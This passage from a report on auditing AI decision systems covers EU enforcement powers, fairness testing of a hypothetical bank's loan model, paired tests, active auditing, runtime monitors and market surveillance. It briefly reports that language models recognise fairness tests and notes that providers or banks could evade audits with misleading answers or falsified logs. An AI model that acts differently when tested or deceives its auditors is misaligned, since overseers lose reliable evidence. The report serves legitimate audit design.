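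Within that territory, the Office can enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it, preserve documents, and submit to inspection. A company that resists may face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. Where national law requires a judge's approval for an inspection, the judge can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but can't ask to see the Office's case file.

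Bodies that enforce equality law can now obtain the documentation the Act requires through the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider or deployer where necessary. Under the Act's text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a national authority that is stuck because a system runs on someone else's general-purpose model can turn to the AI Office. The Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. Neither provision gives a rejected applicant any access.

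### Platform algorithms

The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines, and places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These large services must assess the risks they create and pay for a yearly independent audit. The European Commission can require them to explain how their algorithms work, including the recommender systems that choose what each user sees, and can order access to the algorithms and databases. Approved researchers can also apply for data.

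The Commission used these powers against the social network X in January 2025. It asked for internal documents on the recommender system and recent changes to it, and ordered X to preserve documents on any changes it made up to the end of that year. It also demanded access to some of X's commercial interfaces, which let software collect data, to examine content moderation and how accounts go viral. The Commission thus sought documents and outside access, but not the model's weights. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine did not settle whether the recommender system broke the law.

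Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, an authority may use information obtained under one of the two Acts to enforce the other only if the company agrees. An oversight program that covered both Acts would have to keep two separate sets of evidence.

### Secrets, privacy and missing data

Companies resist deeper access mainly because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe three ways of reducing that risk:

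- The company can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses through an interface. Auditors might first develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.
- Auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites.
- The law can bind auditors to confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as it does in financial auditing.

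Designing a safe interface is still difficult. Some harmless-looking outputs, such as the product of a model's weights and its activations, may let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs and private retrieval are designed to check a claim without exposing the data behind it. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

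Cofone and Strandburg point out that trade secrets are a weak excuse for withholding the bank's approval rates. The logs behind those rates raise a privacy problem, because they contain the income and debts of real people. Removing names may not be enough, since a zip code, a salary and a loan amount can together identify someone.

Data on race and health are the hardest to obtain because European data protection law restricts their use. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends that permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. To use the data, a company must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, limit who can see the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The permission does not require the newly covered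 companies to test for bias.

The condition that no other party may receive or access the data causes trouble for outside auditors. A bank that relies on this permission can't send an auditor a file of applicants marked by ethnicity. It could run the auditor's program on its own computers and return only the ratio, but the auditor would then have to trust that the bank ran the program honestly and on the right data. Once the data is deleted, a second auditor may also be unable to repeat the first one's calculation.

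In the United States, lending rules generally forbid lenders from asking about race, with exceptions such as home loans. Auditors therefore often estimate it from an applicant's surname and neighbourhood, and errors in the estimates can change the audit's result. Suppose the two groups at the imaginary bank are the same size and the estimate misclassifies a random 20% of each. The applicants labelled A would have an approval rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%, and those labelled B a rate of 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%. The parity gap shrinks from 15 points to 9, and the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, above the four-fifths benchmark. If the errors follow income or neighbourhood, the measured gap could be larger or smaller than the real one.

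Health data doesn't have even a rough substitute, because an applicant's surname doesn't reveal an illness such as cancer. The bank could ask applicants to volunteer the information, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. An auditor could still test for health discrimination by submitting invented applications that include signs of illness, but would learn little about how many sick people the bank had turned away.

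### Examiners inside the company

American bank regulators have long stationed examiners permanently at the largest banks. Some AI companies have begun something similar with outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

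Earlier arrangements gave outsiders much less access. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, with outside teams using their own methods. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR received a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report that included five passages left out of the public one. It could ask about what it had read, but it depended on Anthropic to choose the documents. Someone inside the company can notice a document that nobody thought to send, or ask an engineer why a test stopped early.

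Resident examiners also have advantages over an oversight program. They can judge whether an explanation is evasive and pursue questions that no one wrote into a test. But they can't read a million decisions, and they may grow reluctant to criticise the company's staff after working alongside them for a few years. A resident team could review more decisions by running oversight programs on the company's own computers, which would also keep the weights and records in the building.

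Anthropic and OpenAI admitted their evaluators voluntarily, whereas a bank can't turn away its regulator's examiners. The evaluators also concentrate on dangerous capabilities and loss of control over AI, and legal compliance is at most a side issue. METR's staff at Anthropic would see nothing of a bank's lending, even if the bank's program ran on an Anthropic model, because the applications and outcomes would be at the bank, where its financial supervisor has the right to look.

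## Testing a closed system by sending it cases

An auditor who can only query the bank's loan program chooses a population, builds a set of cases, sends them, calculates a measure and its margin of error, and decides whether the program passes. The arithmetic is simple, but it can't correct for a badly chosen set of cases.

### Choosing and sending the cases

The population is the set of people the conclusion will cover. For the bank, this would normally be everyone who applies for a loan, not every adult who lives near a branch. The *audit set* is the set of cases the auditor sends to the system, or draws from its records, to measure it. It should have the same mix of incomes, debts and loan sizes as the population.

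Suppose the program approves 80% of applicants with low debts and 30% of applicants with high debts, regardless of group. If 60% of group A's applicants have low debts but only 30% of group B's do, the program approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, as at the imaginary bank. An auditor who invented applications for each group, half with low debts and half with high debts, would measure a 55% approval rate for both and report no gap.

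Outside auditors often don't know the right mix of cases to send. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on audits that protect privacy, notes that they are unlikely to know how the training data were distributed, so they have to make up their own queries. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* tests how much this matters by dividing a collection of online comments among 20 simulated auditors, each of whom estimated the difference in how often a language model flagged comments about two groups as toxic. When the auditors held similar comments, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14. With the most uneven division, they spanned 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction.

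The researchers added up the raw counts from all the auditors and calculated one gap from the totals. Averaging the auditors' estimates would not have helped, because a collection with a handful of comments about one group would have counted as much as a collection with hundreds. Consumer groups that each hold a few dozen loan applications could add up their counts in the same way without showing one another the applications.

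The way an auditor sends the cases can also change the result. A credit model made of decision trees gives the same answer each time it receives the same application, but a language model may not. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five language models. When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average. That was about twice the largest effect of race in the same rankings, although the difference was within the margin of error. An auditor who always listed one group first could mistake this effect of order for discrimination.

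Random variation can also look like bias. An early draft of *AgentFairBench* compared the spread of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two runs on the same file. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which the researchers took for a substantial disparity. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores averages about 2.25 times the gap between two, so chance explained nearly all of the apparent disparity. The corrected method compares the spread across six groups with the spread across six repeated runs.

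### How many cases are enough

If the program approves 2,100 of 3,500 applicants from group A and 1,575 of 3,500 from group B, the measured rates are 60% and 45%, and the parity gap is 0.15. The auditor then has to state how far that figure could be from the true gap.

Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory from 1963, gives one answer. If the auditor draws n cases at random, the chance that the measured approval rate misses the true rate by t or more is at most

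2 × exp(−2nt²)

Suppose the auditor wants the gap to be within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence. The errors in the two rates could point in opposite directions, so each rate has to be within 0.025. The auditor can also divide the 5% risk of failure equally, allowing 2.5% for each group. Setting 2 × exp(−2n × 0.025²) equal to 0.025 and solving for n gives

n = ln(80) ÷ (2 × 0.025²) = 4.382 ÷ 0.00125 ≈ 3,506

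The auditor needs about 3,500 cases per group, or 7,000 altogether.

The usual survey formula gives a much smaller number, about 750 cases per group at the imaginary bank, but it relies on an approximation and on the approval rates themselves. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any approval rates and any number of cases, so an auditor who expects the bank's lawyers to attack the calculation may prefer the larger number.

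| Margin of error for the gap | Cases per group, Hoeffding | Cases per group, survey formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 880 | 190 |
| 0.05 | 3,500 | 750 |
| 0.02 | 21,900 | 4,700 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Both columns assume that the auditor draws cases at random from the right population. If the audit set has the wrong mix of debts, adding cases narrows the margin but doesn't correct the resulting error.

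With 3,500 cases per group, the true rates could be as far apart as 62.5% and 42.5% or as close as 57.5% and 47.5%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.83. Although the measured ratio is 0.75, the auditor could not rule out that the bank meets the four-fifths benchmark. Ruling that out by the same method would take about 7,900 cases per group.

The auditor reaches a verdict by comparing the estimated gap with a tolerance. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* calls a system fair if the gap is no larger than a tolerance chosen by whoever commissions the audit. This rule ignores the margin of error. *Audit Me If You Can* suggests declaring a breach only if the whole range of plausible values lies above the legal standard. At the bank the range is 0.10 to 0.20, so the auditor would declare a breach if the tolerance were 0.05. If it were 0.12, the auditor would need to send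 more cases before deciding.

The stricter rule protects companies from false accusations, but it gives them a reason to limit queries. If the bank allowed only 500 queries per group, Hoeffding's inequality would put the gap between 0.02 and 0.28, and the auditor could not find a breach at a tolerance of 0.05. The law or the audit contract therefore has to guarantee enough queries for a verdict. It also has to deal with companies that give the auditor different answers from those they give customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses this problem for this kind of audit.

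### Paired testing

In a paired test, the auditor sends the same file twice, changing only a protected trait or a signal of one, such as a name. The auditor can attribute a different decision to that change only if the program always gives the same answer to the same file.

Regulators used this method on people long before they used it on software. The US housing department and the Urban Institute, a research organisation, have sent matched testers to people selling and renting out homes since the late 1970s. In 2016 the CFPB announced a $10.6 million settlement with BancorpSouth, the first case in which it disclosed using testers for enforcement, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2016). The bank did not admit wrongdoing.

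The CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024) describes a later study with the Justice Department. Fifty pairs of testers, each with one Black and one white member, posed as small-business owners at bank branches in New York and Virginia. Each pair visited a different branch, because staff who saw several similar customers might have recognised the test. The Black testers had slightly stronger finances on paper. Lenders expressed interest in an application from 40% of the white testers and 23% of the Black testers, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases Study on Differential Treatment* (2024).

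Software can run thousands of pairs. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income and loan amount, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of job candidates and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

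Most pairs in such a test tell the auditor nothing about bias, because both files get the same answer. A standard calculation called McNemar's test uses only the pairs that split. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the white-sounding name alone got the interview in 953 pairs and the Black-sounding name alone in 443. The difference of 510 pairs out of 24,024 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test subtracts 1 from the difference, squares the result and divides by the number of split pairs:

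(510 − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If there were no real gap, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 13 models released in 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black-sounding names. An auditor therefore can't assume which group a language model will favour.

Paired tests and representative audit sets help answer different legal questions. In the example where debts alone explain the bank's 15-point gap, a paired test would find no difference, because changing the name on an application doesn't change the debts. That result would help the bank against a claim of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact. Under the CFPB's new lending rule, the paired test matters more. It still can't prove intent, since a model may have learned to react to names without anyone intending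 it.

*AgentFairBench* acknowledges that names suggesting race also suggest social class, and that no test based on names can fully separate the two. Many credit models never receive a name. To test those, an auditor can change the zip code instead, but must then check whether the lender had another reason to use it, such as local house prices.

Another difficulty is that language models easily spot the pairs. Vohra and Ravikiran gave their models four candidates with identical files and different names, then asked what the request had been for. The models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when answering in their own words, and every time when choosing from a list. They also ranked all four candidates equal in every such case, but they did the same when the files differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties were not evidence of fairness towards any group.

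To get usable rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison by giving the four candidates files of different quality and rotating the names, so that across many requests each race appeared equally often with strong and weak files. They planned 36 comparisons between demographic groups, covering ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in all three fields. None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check that the method could detect them. It measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably distinguish 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The results therefore rule out large disparities in these tests but not small ones.

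Despite their precautions, one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments gave a misleading result. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black candidates' scores by 0.32 points, but the groups had received different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. They recommend that an audit use several question formats, include a planted disparity and check that every subgroup received comparable files.

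### Choosing the most informative questions

Random sampling wastes queries on cases whose answers the auditor could have guessed. Active auditing uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) began the theory of doing this for the parity gap. *Audit Me If You Can* extends the approach to large language models with a method called bounded active fairness auditing, which works as follows:

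1. The auditor sends a small sample, balanced across the groups, and records the system's scores.
2. The auditor trains two small models to imitate the system. Both must reproduce the recorded scores closely, but the training pushes one towards the largest possible gap between the groups and the other towards the smallest.
3. The auditor runs both imitations on the cases not yet sent and picks those on which they disagree most.
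4. The auditor sends those cases, retrains the imitations on the new answers and repeats the process until the two gaps are close together. The estimate is the midpoint between them.

At the bank, both imitations would probably approve an applicant with a high income and no debts, so the auditor would learn little by sending that application. The imitations might give different answers for applicants from group B whose debts take up 40% of their income. The bank's real decisions on those applicants would rule out one imitation or the other.

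The researchers tested the method on a comment-moderation model they had deliberately biased and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which they asked to infer people's occupations from short biographies. They compared the method with stratified sampling by counting the queries each needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a target.

| System | Target error | Active auditing | Stratified sampling |
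|---|---|---|---|
| Biased moderation model | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Biased moderation model | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

Active auditing needed fewer queries than ordinary sampling, with reductions ranging from 41-fold to less than a third. The reduction was largest when the bias was severe and the auditor wanted a precise answer. With GPT-4.1-mini, active auditing did worse than ordinary sampling for about the first 100 queries.

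The 144 queries can't replace the 3,500 per group in the Hoeffding calculation. An average error below 0.02 is a weaker guarantee than 95% confidence, and the study measured the difference between groups in how well a system ranks positive cases above negative ones, not the parity gap. For the bank, the auditor would check how often, in each group, the program scores a borrower who would repay above one who would not. That requires knowing who would repay, which nobody knows for rejected applicants.

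The method needs fewer queries but more computing, since the auditor has to keep retraining the imitations. If the bank lets an auditor send 7,000 applications for almost nothing, random sampling is simpler and its margin of error is easier to defend. Active auditing makes more sense when each query is expensive or the company limits how many it will answer. Its upper and lower bounds depend on how well the small models imitate the large one. They contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the moderation model but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, and the researchers advise against treating them as a guarantee in such cases.

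### Agents as mystery shoppers

Some systems can be reached only through a website with menus, forms and several pages, so an auditor has to submit cases the way a customer would. AI agents that can operate a web browser now do this, much as human testers visit a bank branch.

In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested an agent on the websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to see the data these companies hold about them. The agent looked for *dark patterns*, designs that mislead or obstruct users, on the pages where people request this data. For instance, a site might demand a government identity document without good reason or scatter its instructions over several pages.

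The researchers took 475 sites from California's register of data brokers and kept the 456 they could reach. To provide a human standard for judging the agent, a person in California worked through 100 randomly chosen sites, stopping just before submitting each request. Two annotators then looked for dark patterns in the recordings. They agreed only moderately on the first 20 sites, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After discussing their differences, they reached 0.74 on the next 20, and one of them labelled the remaining 60. The researchers kept the eight types of dark pattern that were common enough to measure.

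The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, then went through the same 100 sites and had to give evidence for every pattern it reported. Sun and colleagues tried four prompts, each adding to the one before. In the table, precision is the share of the agent's reports that matched the human labels, and recall is the share of the human-labelled patterns the agent found.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
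|---|---|---|---|
| Task and definitions only | 70.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Adds the role of an auditor | 63.6% | 49.9% | 73.3% |
| Adds worked examples | 83.5% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| Adds step-by-step reasoning | 86.7% | 88.0% | 74.4% |

Telling the agent to act as an auditor made it report more patterns, but half of its reports were wrong. The examples helped most, and the further gain from step-by-step reasoning could have been due to chance. Some of the examples came from the same 100 sites the researchers used to score the agent. The researchers had removed company details from the examples, but accuracy on unfamiliar sites might still be lower, and nobody labelled the other 356 sites by hand.

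The agent's detection rate varied with the type of pattern. It found 91% of the cases in which a site added unnecessary steps, which are visible on a single page, but only 40.5% of the cases of hidden information, where it might have had to open a collapsed section or notice a disguised link.

The agent completed the process on 81% of the sites (87% of the labelled ones and 79% of the rest). The browser software had reported higher figures, 95% and 89%, because it counted some half-finished forms as successes. About a quarter of the failures came from crashes, timeouts and similar faults, and another quarter from CAPTCHAs and other anti-bot barriers, which the researchers did not try to evade. The accuracy figures exclude the sites where the agent failed. If dark patterns were equally common on those sites, the agent found about 65% of all the patterns on the 100 labelled sites, rather than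 74%.

Checking all 456 sites would cost roughly $240, at an average of about $0.52 each. Sun and colleagues recommend such agents for triage, with people judging the borderline cases, and do not conclude that any company broke the law. Triage seems the right use for a tool that misses at least a quarter of what it looks for. A regulator could use its reports to decide which sites to examine first, but not to clear the others.

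The study audited privacy-request pages, not a model that makes decisions about people, so its accuracy figures don't show how well an agent would detect discrimination at the bank. That agent would have to submit complete loan applications, and invented applicants might fail the bank's identity and credit checks before the loan program considered them, unless the bank or its supervisor arranged test accounts.

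Poland's consumer protection authority, UOKiK, is adopting a similar tool for online shops. In March 2026 it announced that it would work with the Polish company Firstscore AI, according to Telepolis' *Polska technologia prześwietli e-sklepy. UOKiK ma nową broń*. More than a dozen agents visit a shop at once and go through the purchase as a customer would. One checks whether the cancel button is hard to see, while another searches the page's code for fake counts of people viewing a product. The company says a check takes about 15 minutes per shop and calls the evidence irrefutable. Officials still make the legal decision, and the error rates reported by Sun and colleagues are a good reason for them to keep doing so.

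### What test cases miss

Test applicants tend to be easier to judge than real ones. The CFPB's testers posed as well-qualified borrowers so that weak finances could not explain a refusal. The CFPB warns that this may understate discrimination, because earlier research found worse treatment of borrowers who only just qualified. The bank's program might likewise approve every strong applicant from both groups and treat the groups differently only near the passing score, so an auditor should include plenty of borderline files. The auditor has to keep those results separate from the estimate of the overall gap, since borderline applicants are only part of the population.

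Any audit set of ordinary size is likely to miss rare violations. Suppose the bank's program misuses health information in one decision out of 50,000. A random set of 7,000 applications would have only about a 13% chance of including even one such case. A search that looks for failures, as *AutoODD*'s agent does, has a better chance of finding one. But the auditor could not use the results to calculate how often the violation happens, because the search favours suspicious cases.

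Other effects appear only when real people respond to the system. Queries to a loan program miss people whom the lender discouraged from applying, and so do its decision logs. Sun and colleagues never submitted their requests, so they could not see whether the data brokers would answer.

What people do after a decision can also affect the parity gap. Suppose the bank lets refused applicants send more documents, and half of those who do then get the loan. If 40% of the refused applicants in group A send documents but only 20% in group B do, the final approval rates are 68% and 50.5%. The parity gap grows from 15 points to 17.5, although the program's outputs on an auditor's test cases would be the same as before. An auditor could find the larger gap only in records of what happened to real applicants after the first decision.

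## Watching live decisions as they are made

A *runtime monitor* is a program that reads a system's decisions as they happen and updates its verdict after each one. At the imaginary bank, it would receive the applicant's group and the outcome for every loan decision, and keep a running estimate of the parity gap with an error bound. The data come from real applicants, so nobody has to invent realistic ones. If the bank also records what happens after a refusal, the monitor can count the people who sent more documents and then got their loan.

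### How a monitor works

Henzinger and colleagues built monitors that treat a bank as an unknown source of events, such as "applicant from A, refused." A monitor needs four counters to track the parity gap, for the applicants and the approvals in each group. After each decision, it recalculates the gap and its margin of error and reports them as a range, such as 0.07 to 0.23, which narrows as decisions accumulate. In their experiments, each update took less than a millisecond. The monitor never examines the lending program, so the bank could let an outside body run it without revealing the model.

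A monitor measures how a program behaves at one bank, which can differ from how it behaves on average. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Picking one at random and tossing it repeatedly is fair on average, but every sequence is lopsided. A software company could similarly sell a program that favours group A at half its client banks and group B at the other half. A monitor at any one bank would find a gap that an audit pooling all the banks would miss.

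These monitors can only raise a warning. The same researchers have built tools that alter a system's decisions to keep them fair. Altering the bank's decisions this way could amount to disparate treatment.

Writing a monitor used to take some skill with specialised languages. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reduces the parity test to one line, which issues a warning if the approval rate for group A differs from the rate for everyone else by more than a chosen threshold. The auditor can apply the line to the bank's whole history or to a sliding window, such as the last 60 days, and watch the rates on a graph. The researchers also rewrote an earlier 30-line test of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, in 13 lines.

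They then connected FairMon to a public EU database in which large platforms must give reasons for their content moderation decisions. Throughout December 2025, the Google Play Store moderated over 90% of reported Italian and English content automatically. The German share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends, which suggests that people handle much of the German content on weekdays. This pattern doesn't show a breach of the law, but a regulator could ask Google about it within days of its appearance.

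FairMon's published examples compare the measured rates with the threshold directly, without a margin of error, which can cause false alarms when there is little data. If a lender's true approval rate is 50% for each group and the threshold is 0.15, the measured gap after ten applicants from each group would exceed the threshold about half the time by chance. FairMon can partly correct for this by pulling early estimates towards a value the auditor expects. If the auditor expects 50% and gives that guess the weight of 100 applicants, 7 approvals out of 10 count as about 52%. This suppresses early alarms, but it also hides a real gap for a while, and the auditor still doesn't know how often the remaining alarms are false.

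### Looking more than once

An ordinary 95% interval works for an auditor who sends 7,000 test cases and calculates the margin of error once, but it doesn't account for a monitor's repeated calculations.

Suppose the bank treats both groups alike, and the auditor raises an alarm whenever the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. A single look produces a false alarm 5% of the time. If the auditor looked at a fresh set of decisions every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. When each look also includes all the earlier decisions, as it does in live monitoring, the risk grows more slowly, but it still grows. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated that a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has a 19% chance of giving at least one false alarm within ten looks and a 37% chance within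 a hundred.

Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. With a *pointwise* bound, the interval has a 95% probability of containing the true gap at any one moment chosen in advance. With a *uniform* bound, there is a 95% probability that the interval contains the true gap at every moment, however long the monitor runs. An auditor who plans to act on the first alarm needs a uniform bound.

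Hoeffding's inequality gives only a pointwise bound, which holds at each step separately but not at all steps together. Henzinger and colleagues prove this with a fair coin. At each toss, the Hoeffding interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average, but it is certain to fail at some toss if the tossing never stops. Their proof relies on an event that may take more than 10¹⁷ tosses to occur, and Hoeffding's interval is so wide that a bank would rarely see a false alarm from it. Still, the auditor needs a specific false-alarm rate to defend in court.

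There is a simple way to get a uniform bound. The auditor has a total allowance of 5% for error and divides it among the checks, giving check number t this share:

0.05 ÷ (t(t + 1))

The first check gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the third about 0.0042. However many checks follow, the shares total less than 0.05, because 1/(t(t + 1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so all but the first and last terms cancel when the shares are added. The chance that any check is wrong therefore stays below 5%. The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues uses nearly the same method, with shares proportional to 1/t².

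The auditor splits each share equally between the two groups, as in the single calculation, and puts it into Hoeffding's inequality. With n decisions per group, the margin of error for the gap at check t is

2 × √( ln(80t(t + 1)) ÷ 2n )

For a single planned look, the term t(t + 1) disappears and the margin is 2 × √(ln(80) ÷ 2n). Suppose the monitor checks the bank after every 40 decisions per group:

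| Check | Decisions per group | Margin, one planned look | Margin, valid at all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 400 | 0.148 | 0.213 |
| 25th | 1,000 | 0.094 | 0.147 |
| 50th | 2,000 | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| 100th | 4,000 | 0.047 | 0.082 |

With 4,000 decisions per group, a single planned look gives the gap to within 0.047, while a monitor's hundredth check gives it to within 0.082. If the measured gap is 0.15 and the tolerance is 0.05, the auditor can declare a breach once the margin of error falls below 0.10. That would take about 880 decisions per group with a single planned look and 2,560 with the monitor, at its 64th check.

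That is roughly three times as many decisions, but the auditor who looks only once has to choose the date in advance. If that date is too early, the result is inconclusive, and looking again later would invalidate the guarantee.

Checking more often widens the monitor's margin surprisingly little. After 4,000 people from each group, the margin would be 0.106 if the monitor had checked after every decision (8,000 checks) and 0.061 if it had checked only four times, after every 1,000 decisions per group. Few banks would need to know their parity gap by the minute, so a monthly check is probably better.

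*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a sharper method. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and takes applicants in pairs, one from each group. Before each pair, the auditor bets part of the money that group A's applicant will do better. If the bet is 30%, the money grows by 30% when the bank approves A's applicant and refuses B's, shrinks by 30% when the reverse happens, and stays the same when both get the same answer.

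This is a fair game if the bank treats the groups alike. By Ville's inequality, a player of a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the money by 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and raise the alarm when the dollar becomes $20, with a false-alarm risk of at most 5%. At the imaginary bank this would take about 140 pairs on average. To show that the gap exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor changes the odds slightly and needs about 300 pairs, compared with the 2,560 decisions per group in the earlier calculation. Both figures assume a well-chosen stake, but in practice the auditor has to learn the best stake from the decisions so far, which takes somewhat longer.

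### Assumptions behind the error bound

All these guarantees assume that the bank's behaviour stays the same. If the bank's program treats both groups alike for nine months and then, after an update, develops a gap of 0.15, the average gap over ten equally busy months is only 0.015. A one-month window would show the whole gap, but with 1,000 decisions per group its margin would stay at about 0.094 however long the monitoring continued. If the bank announces its updates, the auditor can restart the count after each one, but detecting unannounced updates is a separate task.

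Henzinger and colleagues' method also requires knowing how one decision relates to the next. When something the monitor can't see, such as a credit score, links successive events, the method needs an upper limit on how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. For a real bank, someone would have to guess that limit. Even in the easiest case, the resulting interval is three times as wide as Hoeffding's, so the monitor needs nine times as many decisions for the same precision.

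Lending decisions also affect the credit scores of future applicants. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that lends to eligible people in two groups at equal rates. If many borrowers in the poorer group then default, their credit scores fall, and a policy that seemed fair widens the gap between the groups. The paper's monitor tracks the difference between the groups' average scores, but it needs figures for how much each repayment or default changes the average. Those figures were known in the simulated lending used to test it, whereas real credit scores also change because of borrowers' dealings with other lenders.

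Errors in the data can mislead a monitor more than chance can. If a random 20% of each group were misclassified, the bank's 15-point gap would look like 9 points, however long the monitor ran.

The logs must also be accurate. Suppose the bank refuses 550 of every 1,000 applicants from group B but records 150 of those refusals as withdrawn applications. The group's approval rate in the log rises from 45% to 53% (450 out of 850), and the gap shrinks to 7 points. The auditor couldn't detect this from the stream of decisions alone and would need a second record that the bank doesn't control.

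### Market surveillance

Stock markets come closest to having such records, because an order leaves traces at both the broker and the exchange. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers, uses hundreds of surveillance algorithms to search trading data for patterns of market manipulation, insider trading and other misconduct. FINRA regulates more than 3,400 firms this way. *Technology*, its own current description, puts the peak load at 600 billion transactions a day.

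Oversight programs evaluate trading algorithms by how they trade, without reading their code. In spoofing, for example, a trader tries to move the price by placing large orders they intend to cancel. A surveillance program can look for an account that repeatedly cancels big sell orders just after making a small purchase. The pattern is the same whether a person or an algorithm placed the orders. But the offence depends on intent, so investigators still have to establish why the orders were placed. For an algorithm, that means asking who designed it and for what purpose.

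The volume of transactions makes false alarms hard to avoid. A program that wrongly flagged one transaction in a billion would produce 600 false alarms on a peak day. This may be one reason FINRA doesn't send every finding to its enforcement staff. According to its *Enhancing Enforcement*, FINRA returns some surveillance results to firms as "report cards" and warns them early about certain problems so that they can correct them outside the enforcement process. Talib, who wrote *Expanding Rapid Remediation* as FINRA's head of surveillance, says such problems may come from a technical glitch or a gap in compliance. FINRA sees activity across the markets for shares, options and bonds, while a firm sees only its own trades.

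FINRA checks orders and trades for problems after they reach the market. Brokers are responsible for stopping bad orders before then. *Algorithmic Trading* states that FINRA's supervision rule covers firms' algorithms, and that even a reasonable programme of controls may not prevent every failure.

### Waymo and the school buses

Outside monitoring of robotaxis in Austin, Texas, was less orderly. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading students with its red lights flashing, and cameras on the Austin Independent School District's buses record vehicles that don't. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) explains that software flags possible violations, staff at the contractor BusPatrol remove the mistakes, and the district's police decide whether to issue tickets. Tickets go to the vehicle's registered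 owner, so nobody had to work out who was driving a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company.

The Austin school district's cameras had recorded Waymo's self-driving cars passing school buses for weeks. Bus drivers had not reported the incidents, and the district reviewed its footage only after news of a similar incident in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, also started with the Atlanta incident. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report. The agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that other incidents were likely.

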